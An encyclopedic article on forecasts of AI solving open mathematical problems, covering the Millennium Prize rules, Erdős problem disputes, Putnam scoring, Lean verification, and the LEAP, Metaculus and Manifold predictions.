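# Forecasts of AI solving open mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems

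## What the forecasts ask and how they are settled

Since 2020, forecasters have put probabilities and dates on artificial intelligence solving famous open problems in mathematics. The best known are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. AI has now settled two of them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI system had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero.

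Many forecasting questions about AI solving open mathematical problems are still unresolved. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules by which someone declares the answer to be yes, no or a particular date. These criteria often require something beyond a correct proof, such as a journal article or a verdict from the Clay institute, so a question can resolve yes years after an AI solves the problem.

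### The problems

At the start of 2026, six Millennium Prize Problems were open: the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, Navier-Stokes, P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis, and Yang-Mills and the mass gap. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for generations. Only the Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether a solution earns the prize.

Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. The site erdosproblems.com lists more than a thousand of them, and they vary enormously in difficulty. Leading specialists have tried and failed to solve some, while hardly anyone has tried others in decades. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, marks each problem as open or solved, and no institute rules on solutions. A problem can stay "open" on the site because nobody has noticed an old paper that answers it.

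The Putnam is a yearly competition for undergraduates in North America, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. None of the problems are open, since the setters already know the solutions. The difficulty is finding complete proofs within a few hours. The competition's graders mark the students' scripts, but an AI is not a contestant, so anyone writing a forecasting question about a perfect score has to specify who will grade the AI's answers.

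### Where the numbers come from

On Manifold, users bet play money, called mana, on questions that other users write. A trader buys shares in "yes" or "no". According to a guide on the EA Forum, a share costs less when the current probability of its outcome is lower. The price therefore serves as a forecast. If a "yes" share costs 0.22 mana and pays 1 mana when the question resolves yes, the market's probability is 22%. A trader who believes the true figure is 40% expects to gain 0.18 mana per share, and buying pushes the price up.

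Manifold does not let users turn mana, its play money, into cash, and argues that competition for prestige is enough to make its prices informative. That may be true where many people trade, but only 17 people had traded in Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, and 48 in another Manifold market on whether AI would solve any Millennium Prize Problem by June 2025. With so few traders, one confident user with enough mana can set the price. The user who wrote the question also usually decides how it resolves.

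Metaculus has no betting. As Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes, anyone can sign up and enter a forecast. The site takes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts, and publishes it as the community prediction. Its weak point is that people enter a number and do not come back, and weighting by recency can do little when there are hardly any new forecasts. On one question about Millennium Prize Problems, with fewer than twenty forecasters, the median date shifted only four months, to a later date, between August 2025 and June 2026, while AI's mathematical ability was rising quickly.

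The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panel has more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and reports a median for each group. It has far more forecasters per question than the other two sites usually have on this subject. But each wave of the survey covers new topics, and the Millennium question was in the second wave, in 2025. The medians won't reflect later developments unless the institute asks the panel the question again.

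### Taking a question apart

Anyone who writes one of these questions has to specify what counts as solved, how much of the work the AI must do, what evidence is sufficient, and the deadline. Changing any one of these can substantially change a reasonable forecast.

LEAP asked how likely it was that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, concluded that "solved" means that the Clay institute has recognised the solution. A claim by the solver, or a report in the New York Times, would not be enough. The Manifold market on Google DeepMind's Navier-Stokes work is much less strict. It requires experts in the field to agree, but does not require journal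 publication or the prize. What counts is unclear in the market for June 2025, which wrongly lists "the Diophantine Equation" among the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems and leaves out P versus NP.

Forecasts differ in how much the AI must contribute. The main distinction is between autonomous solutions, in which the AI produces the whole mathematical argument and people only set the task, and AI-assisted solutions, in which both contribute ideas. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an autonomous solution, as its title shows. LEAP's test, which is much easier to pass, is whether five specialists would agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

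The Navier-Stokes proof shows that the strict wording can be hard to apply. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the result under the direction of mathematicians at OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) pointed out that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. That seems clearly to count as substantial assistance. Whether it counts as "operating independently" depends on what the direction consisted of, which someone has to judge. For Erdős problems, the AI may also locate a solution that a person published long ago, which is called a literature find.

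Question writers most often misunderstand the institutions they rely on when they specify what evidence will count. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires either a peer-reviewed paper in a recognised journal or "an officially accepted CMI submission". The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) does not take submissions, according to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, so in practice only the journal paper can meet the requirement.

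The deadline can apply to the proof, its publication or an official verdict. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, closed forecasting at the end of 2029 and scheduled the answer for the end of 2034. LEAP's earliest date allows no such gap. Mayland noticed that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution had to be published before the end of 2025 for the answer to be yes by 2027, and he put the chance at 2%.

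### The Clay rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the full conditions, which the institute's board adopted in September 2018. The institute may award a prize only if:

1. a "Qualifying Outlet" has published the proposed solution;
2. at least two years have passed since that publication;
3. mathematicians around the world have generally accepted the solution;
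4. the solution answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The institute alone judges whether a solution is accepted and whether it answers the official description. Its short summary for the public lists only the first three conditions, which are the ones Mayland used.

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with named editors, a published refereeing process and a listing in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical literature. The institute keeps no list of such outlets and will not certify one in advance, though it can relax the conditions if experts advise that a published solution is probably right. Posting a proof on a company's website does not ordinarily start the two-year waiting period. So even if a suitable journal had published the Navier-Stokes proof on the day it was announced, the prize could not be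 awarded before September 2028.

Two years is only the minimum. The institute first looks for signs of general acceptance, such as articles, books, conferences and awards. If it then decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them specialists in the area, who report "within a reasonable time". The institute refuses requests to recognise a solution's status and keeps its deliberations private for fifty years, so nobody can speed up the process or get an interim ruling that would help to resolve a forecasting question.

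For Navier-Stokes and P versus NP, the rules allow a resolution in either direction, so OpenAI's proof that a fluid can develop a singularity (a point where the solution stops being smooth) is as eligible as a proof of permanent smoothness would have been. For the other problems, a counterexample goes through the same evaluation. The institute may decide that it resolves the problem, or that it only exposes a special case that a better formulation would exclude. In the second case, the author may get a small award from other funds.

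The institute must also decide who gets credit for a solution. It can award the prize to one person or split it among several solvers or their heirs, and it pays special attention to earlier published insights on which the solution depends. Its rules have no provision for a solution found by an AI. If the institute cannot decide whether the solution is correct, who should get credit or whether an award is appropriate, it may give no prize. A forecasting question that depends on the prize being awarded could therefore resolve no because of a dispute over credit, even if mathematicians agree that the proof is correct.

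The Clay Mathematics Institute has not dropped any of this in response to the events of 2026. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes its process as "deliberately unhurried". In November the institute listed Navier-Stokes under "Active" and the Riemann hypothesis still under "Unsolved", according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), of 4 December, acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but stands by their principles, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

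### The one precedent

The Clay institute has awarded the prize once, for the Poincaré conjecture, which says that a closed three-dimensional shape on which every loop can shrink to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman posted a proof online in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003. Other mathematicians spent years working through it. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott finished detailed notes on it in 2006, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote it out as a book in 2007. The institute awarded the prize on 18 March 2010, and Perelman declined it.

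Perelman's prize came seven years and four months after the first paper of his proof. The same interval from September 2026 would end in January 2034, too late for any question that needs the institute's verdict by 2030. One case is weak evidence, and the institute decided it before the 2018 rules existed. Establishing that Perelman's argument was complete took much of that time, and a computer can now do this quickly. But Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and the institute wants people to understand it.

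### What a Lean check leaves to people

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is worked out from the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, in far more steps than anyone would want to check by hand. Users build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, so they can cite standard results instead of proving them again. Formalization used to be very slow. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, but in 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

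The computer cannot settle whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

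People would notice that particular slip, because no one could prove the statement. A slip that made the theorem true but easier would be more dangerous, because the proof would then pass. A correct formal proof may also prove something other than the intended theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counted around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did).

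For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the day after the proof's release, reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement. Several separate checkers had also confirmed the proof, a sensible precaution because Lean has had a bug in its logic-checking core. Other Millennium Prize Problems will need more human work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

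Once people have vetted the statement, a Lean check can settle within days whether a proof is correct. It does not show how much of the argument came from the AI, and it does not count as publication in a qualifying outlet.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast once the question has resolved. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score 0.02² = 0.0004 if the answer is no and 0.98² = 0.9604 if it is yes. A 20% forecast would score 0.04 for no and 0.64 for yes.

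Squaring the error in the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome and higher is better. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely does best by claiming 100%, for an expected score of 0.80 against 0.68 for saying 80%. With the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%.

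But the score measures how well someone predicted the question's resolution, which can differ from what happened in mathematics. Mayland put the probability for 2027 near zero because of the two-year rule, so he didn't need to judge how good AI would be at mathematics by then. AI settled two of the problems in 2026, but under his reading of the question, the 2% forecast would still earn a nearly perfect score.

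## Erdős problems and the Putnam: disputes over what AI had solved

News of a solution to an Erdős problem can spread before mathematicians have checked it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5, then the company's latest model, had solved ten of these problems, but people had already published the solutions.

### Ten old solutions

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches, and when he asked about an Erdős problem, it pointed him to a paper with the answer. According to Scientific American, Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find existing full solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

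According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. "Previously unsolved" was wrong, though "found" could mean either locating a proof or discovering one.

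Thomas Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as saying that a problem's "open" status on his site only means that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". All ten solutions came from existing papers that GPT-5 had found.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the mistake "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had found existing papers.

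Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But ChatGPT's response to Sawhney had mentioned that there was a reference, and it was Weil who presented the solutions as new.

Finding the papers was useful because it helped clear away obscure problems, as new proofs do. Bloom had hoped to clear these away and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", as he wrote in a blog post quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and people who answered his questions did not always know that he had asked them. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper.

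For some months, finding existing solutions in the literature was also most of what AI contributed. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly through literature search. The same article, which Human Progress quotes, reported at least two problems for which a language model had constructed an original proof with little human input. Forecasting the number of status changes on the site in that period therefore mostly meant forecasting how well AI could search the literature.

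### Problem 124

In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle produced a proof within hours. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

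The problem is whether every large enough integer is a sum of distinct powers of whole numbers from a given set, such as 3, 4 and 7. Erdős stated it in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that without this hypothesis, the conjecture follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

Brown's criterion applies to an increasing list of whole numbers that starts with 1. If each number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, then every positive integer is a sum of numbers from the list, with no repeats. The powers of two are the simplest example. Sums of 1, 2 and 4 cover every number from 1 to 7, and including 8 extends this to every number up to 15.

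Alexeev had said he believed the Lean statement was faithful to a stronger version of the conjecture on Bloom's page. The mistake was in Erdős's own papers, so comparing the Lean code with the website would not have caught it. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community whether the result was a big deal, Kevin Buzzard answered that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who cares about Erdős problems should confirm the statement.

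Aristotle's proof is correct, and nobody else had noticed that the version on the site was easy. But the harder version, which includes the hypothesis Erdős left out, is a different problem. The proof would count for a forecasting question based on the site's literal wording, but not for one based on the problem Erdős intended.

### Checking later claims

To solve an Erdős problem in the fullest sense, an AI must prove the statement Erdős intended, using a proof nobody has published and no ideas from people. GPT-5's ten solutions were not new, and Aristotle proved an easier statement.

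Novelty is hard to establish because an overlooked paper may already contain a solution. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof for Erdős problem 333. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem that no person had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. A forecasting question that resolved as soon as the proof appeared would have resolved incorrectly.

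By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728. It asks how far a + b can exceed n when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof shows that the gap can be as large as a multiple of the logarithm of n. Barreto used Aristotle to produce a Lean proof, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT rewrite that proof as ordinary mathematics. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system".

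This claim has held up much better. According to the acknowledgements in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, the forum user KoishiChan searched the literature and Tao found further papers. They found similar results with similar proofs, but not this one. Tao wrote that the solution was "in the spirit of the problem" as the site's community had reconstructed it, based on their judgement of what Erdős meant. He also noticed that the argument gives a stronger result than the proof states, since the gap can grow faster than any power of the logarithm.

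Tao described the AI as having worked "more or less" autonomously, because it had received some feedback after an initial attempt. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. Misleading the model in this way supplies no mathematics, so it still counts as only setting the task. Feedback is harder to classify, since a remark about what a problem means can help as much as an idea for the proof.

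In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported results that left less room for such doubts. Their best agent autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, resolved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. The team used only problems that already had a formal statement, so a flaw in one of those statements, like the one in problem 124, remained possible.

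OpenAI took more care with its next big Erdős result. On 20 May 2026 it announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom was among those who reviewed the proof, and nine mathematicians commented on it in a companion paper. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

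### How many problems AI has solved

The totals on Bloom's site don't show how many problems AI solved, because they include problems that people solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) charts the database that Bloom and Tao maintain. On 17 October 2026, the database had 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open. Lean proofs existed for 313 of the resolved problems. The resolved share had risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot, but Willems cautions that the release dates of AI models do not show which model, if any, helped with a problem.

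The pace before AI gives some idea of its effect. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, or between five and six a month, and some of those were also rediscoveries of old proofs. AI tools helped to move about 100 within months. But the count of AI solutions depends on how much help qualifies, and sometimes on whether mathematicians consider a problem solved. They can disagree, for example, when someone proves a statement for all large integers but leaves a finite calculation.

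A count also gives easy and hard problems equal weight. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, Bloom chose 68 especially difficult and interesting problems that were open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each of the five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

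With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Having to write proofs in Lean probably held the models back. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines long once others formalized it.

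By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That figure includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed.

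Outsiders rarely know how many problems a company tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection" of results. Tao also objected that outsiders often can't tell what the solutions cost, how much people guided the AI, or how much was already in the literature. Early in 2026, a database of attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A low success rate can still produce many solutions if attempts are cheap, so forecasters need to estimate the number of attempts as well as the models' ability.

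### How a forecasting question would treat these claims

Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has rules that address most of these disputes, although it covers famous conjectures in general. It includes the problems listed as open in Wikipedia's list of conjectures as of 1 August 2025. A majority of mathematicians must accept the proof, and the market stays open long enough for disputes to arise. A problem that a person had already solved does not count. If people and AI worked together, the AI must have done more than 90% of the work.

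Under those rules, Weil's claim would have failed even if all ten problems had been on the list, because people had solved them first. The delay would also have given Bloom time to object. The rule about collaboration is weaker, since nobody can measure 90% of a proof.

Only about two dozen people had traded in the market, and its prices were not very informative. On 29 October 2025, the chance of a solution on Manifold was 17% before 2026 and 18% before 2027. Taken literally, these prices implied that the first solution was far more likely to come in the last two months of 2025 than in all of 2026. By 14 December, the two figures were 3% and 13%. The chance for "before 2027" rose to 29% in April 2026, then stood at 21% in a copy that Coinrithm carried in June. In April the market also gave 68% for "before 2032" and 66% for "before 2033", which cannot both be right, since any solution before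 2032 is also before 2033.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the famous conjectures on such a list, so Levent Alpöge's proof in November 2026 makes the 90% rule important. If the market's creator decides that the AI did enough of the work, April's 29% probability for "before 2027" will have a Brier score of 0.50. If nothing in 2026 qualifies, the score will be 0.08.

Whether the October 2025 claim counted would have depended on the wording of the forecasting question. LEAP's test for a Millennium Prize Problem requires the AI's contribution to be original, so the same test for Erdős problems would have excluded the solutions GPT-5 found in the literature. But a question that required only that AI cause Bloom to change ten problems from "open" to "solved" could have resolved yes, even though GPT-5 had not proved anything new.

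### A perfect score on the Putnam

The disputes over the Putnam are about the conditions, since novelty is not an issue. Contestants get two three-hour sessions of six problems each. They write their proofs in ordinary prose, and graders can give partial credit.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam. That was far above the best human score, but a forecasting question that required a perfect score would still resolve no. The exam was also almost a year old by then, and solutions were online, so a strict question would require a new exam.

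AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom, solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam in Lean, though it finished the last of them after the contestants' time had run out. This is a perfect score if the term means a correct solution to every problem, but not if it means 120 points under exam conditions, since AxiomProver took extra time and the competition's graders did not mark its proofs.

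Lean removes most of the uncertainty about grading, but it makes the problem's wording more important. Many Putnam problems ask for a value or for all the objects with some property, and a Lean theorem has to include the answer. If a person writes the answer into the theorem, the AI only has to prove it correct, while a contestant has to find it first. A question writer who wants to accept Lean proofs should therefore require the AI to supply the answer.

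## What forecasters expected for the Millennium Prize Problems

Before September 2026, most forecasters thought AI would probably solve a Millennium Prize Problem eventually, but not before 2030. The largest set of forecasts came from the second wave of LEAP, in 2025. The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

### The LEAP survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Mathematicians were not a separate group, though at least one respondent was a mathematician.

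The deadlines were the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full resolution criteria. A yes requires credible reports by the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. If people found the solution, at least three of LEAP's five specialists must also agree that the help was substantial. If the Clay institute reports nothing, the answer is no.

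LEAP requires recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, but its criteria do not mention the prize. A statement from the institute that someone has solved a problem might be enough, even before the two-year wait is over. Forecasters who assumed the wait applied were therefore judging a stricter condition than those who did not.

The experts' answers varied widely:

| Deadline (end of year) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 90th percentile |
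| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65.4% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

Superforecasters and experts gave almost identical forecasts for 2030, 20.5% and 20.4%, and the public's forecasts were similar. The disagreement was within the groups. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

If the three medians are treated as one person's forecast, which they need not be, they imply a rough annual chance of a solution, given that there has been none so far. That chance is about 4.5% until the end of 2027, 4% from 2028 to 2030, and 7% in the 2030s. People had solved one problem in the 25 years since 2000, which is also about 4% a year. For the near term, the median expert in effect expected AI to contribute to solutions about as often as mathematicians had produced them without it.

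The two-year wait should have made the rate close to zero until the end of 2027 and higher afterwards. The medians do not follow this pattern, so many experts probably did not know about the wait or did not think it applied.

### What the experts disagreed about

Panelists also explained their forecasts in writing. Murphy and colleagues found that panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his claim or discounted it as corporate talk. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis had an interest in sounding optimistic, but he also knew about unpublished work that the Clay institute's president may not have seen.

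Panelists also disagreed about benchmarks. In 2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A mathematician on the panel objected that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium Prize Problem. Several panelists pointed out that models still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

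The main technical argument for a low forecast was that language models recombine known ideas, while these problems need new ones. The mathematician wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Another panelist argued that training a model to surpass experts might be much harder than training it to match them, because reinforcement learning needs problems where correct answers can be identified and rewarded. Lean partly addresses this problem, since it can check a proof that no person has found. Panelists with high forecasts expected language models to work alongside Lean and tools such as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing Lean proofs.

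Some of the arguments for low forecasts were weaker. One panelist wrote that there was little economic incentive to build such systems, but Google DeepMind already had a team working on one of the problems. Another put the probability that "any of the conjectures can be solved at all" at no more than 60%. Solving any one of the six would be enough, so this implied at least a 40% chance that none of them could be solved.

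Many panelists with low forecasts thought the Clay rules made both 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. They were right about 2027 if the two-year wait applied, but they overstated the obstacle for 2030, because a solution published by the end of 2028 could still qualify if the institute acted quickly.

### Dan Mayland's forecast

The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was twice the median, although he applied the two-year wait in full. He explained his reasoning in his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute.

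He thought the phrase "substantially assist" was highly subjective, even with a panel of five mathematicians to interpret it, so he allowed for some uncertainty about how they would apply it.

He then looked for a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. One solution since 2000 suggests one every 25 years, but Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier-Stokes equations date from 1822 and P versus NP from 1971, and he estimated that the problems were about 100 years old on average.

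The estimate depends heavily on when counting starts. Mayland counts 100 years for each of the seven problems, which gives one solution in 700 problem-years and about a 4% chance of solving at least one of the six open problems within five years. Counting from 2000 gives one solution in 25 years and a chance of about 18%. Mayland's rate is too low because the Clay Institute picked problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the earlier years could not have included a solution. Counting from 2000 avoids this bias, but one solution is very little to base a rate on.

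Mayland was unsure how to interpret benchmarks. He thought FrontierMath's Tier 4 was somewhat closer to the Millennium Prize Problems than the olympiad was, but that the prize problems needed deep thought over very long periods. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The prize problems might be less difficult for AI than they look to people, so he tried not to let their reputation lower his forecast too much.

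Hassabis's remark influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Hassabis had said that the result would come "in the next year or year and a half", or by about July 2026, but had not named the problem. Murphy and colleagues quote a panelist who said that press reports later identified it as Navier-Stokes and described a team of 20 people who had worked on it discreetly for three years. Mayland could not check the mathematics, so he had to judge whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating.

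The remark helps to explain why Mayland's forecast jumps from 2% to 40% in three years. If a journal published a solution in mid-2026, the Clay institute could recognise it from mid-2028, too late for the 2027 forecast but in time for the 2030 one. But the institute would have to move much faster than it did for the Poincaré conjecture, where recognition took more than seven years. If Mayland saw a two-thirds chance that a journal would publish a solution in time, the 40% forecast would imply a 60% chance that the institute would then recognise it by the end of 2030.

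Mayland also did a "pre-mortem", in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He thought he might have believed too much of the hype about AI or overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine. He considered the second mistake more likely, because Google DeepMind was already using AI on one of the problems and the AI would improve.

When the interviewer told Mayland that the medians for 2030 were about 20%, he said he had expected other panelists to give Hassabis's remark more weight. He suggested that some had never seen it, and that the Clay rules might have led others to give lower forecasts. Both explanations are plausible. The median shows little about panelists' reasoning, since someone could give 20% because AI seemed too weak or because the Clay institute seemed too slow.

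### Metaculus

In 2020, isinlor asked on Metaculus whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem. The community prediction hardly moved in a year of rapid progress, going from 40% in December 2024 (223 forecasters) to 38% in November 2025 (230 forecasters).

This forecast is about whether AI will be the first to solve one of the problems, not when that will happen. Someone who expected no solution before 2060 but was sure that AI would find the first one should have answered close to 100%. The answer would have been no if a mathematician had solved a problem without AI in 2027 and an AI had solved another a month later.

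Forecasting whether AI will solve the next problem by a particular date requires combining the 38% with a forecast of timing. In November 2025, 61 Metaculus forecasters had a median of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone. If who solves the problem and when were independent, the chance that AI would solve it by then would be half of 38%, or 19%, close to the LEAP median for 2030. The combined figure should be somewhat higher, because rapid progress in AI would make both an early solution and a solution by AI more likely.

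Forecasters were much more optimistic on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* In January 2025, when the question had already closed to new forecasts, its community prediction was 58%, from 182 forecasters. That implies a median date before 2028, almost four years earlier than the median on the timing question. Different rules might explain part of the gap. If they don't, at least one of the two predictions was badly off, and the one with three times as many forecasters was not necessarily more accurate.

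Metaculus also had a question on when each of the six remaining problems would be solved. In November 2025, the median dates from its 21 forecasters were May 2052 for Yang-Mills and the mass gap, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP. These dates can be consistent with a first solution by 2031. If each of the six problems had an independent 11% chance of being solved by then, the chance of at least one solution would be about 50%.

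The strictest Metaculus question required an AI "operating independently" to settle a problem and have the work published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. A proof that the problem is undecidable, meaning the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove it, also counted. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035, and 17 forecasters put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 26.5%.

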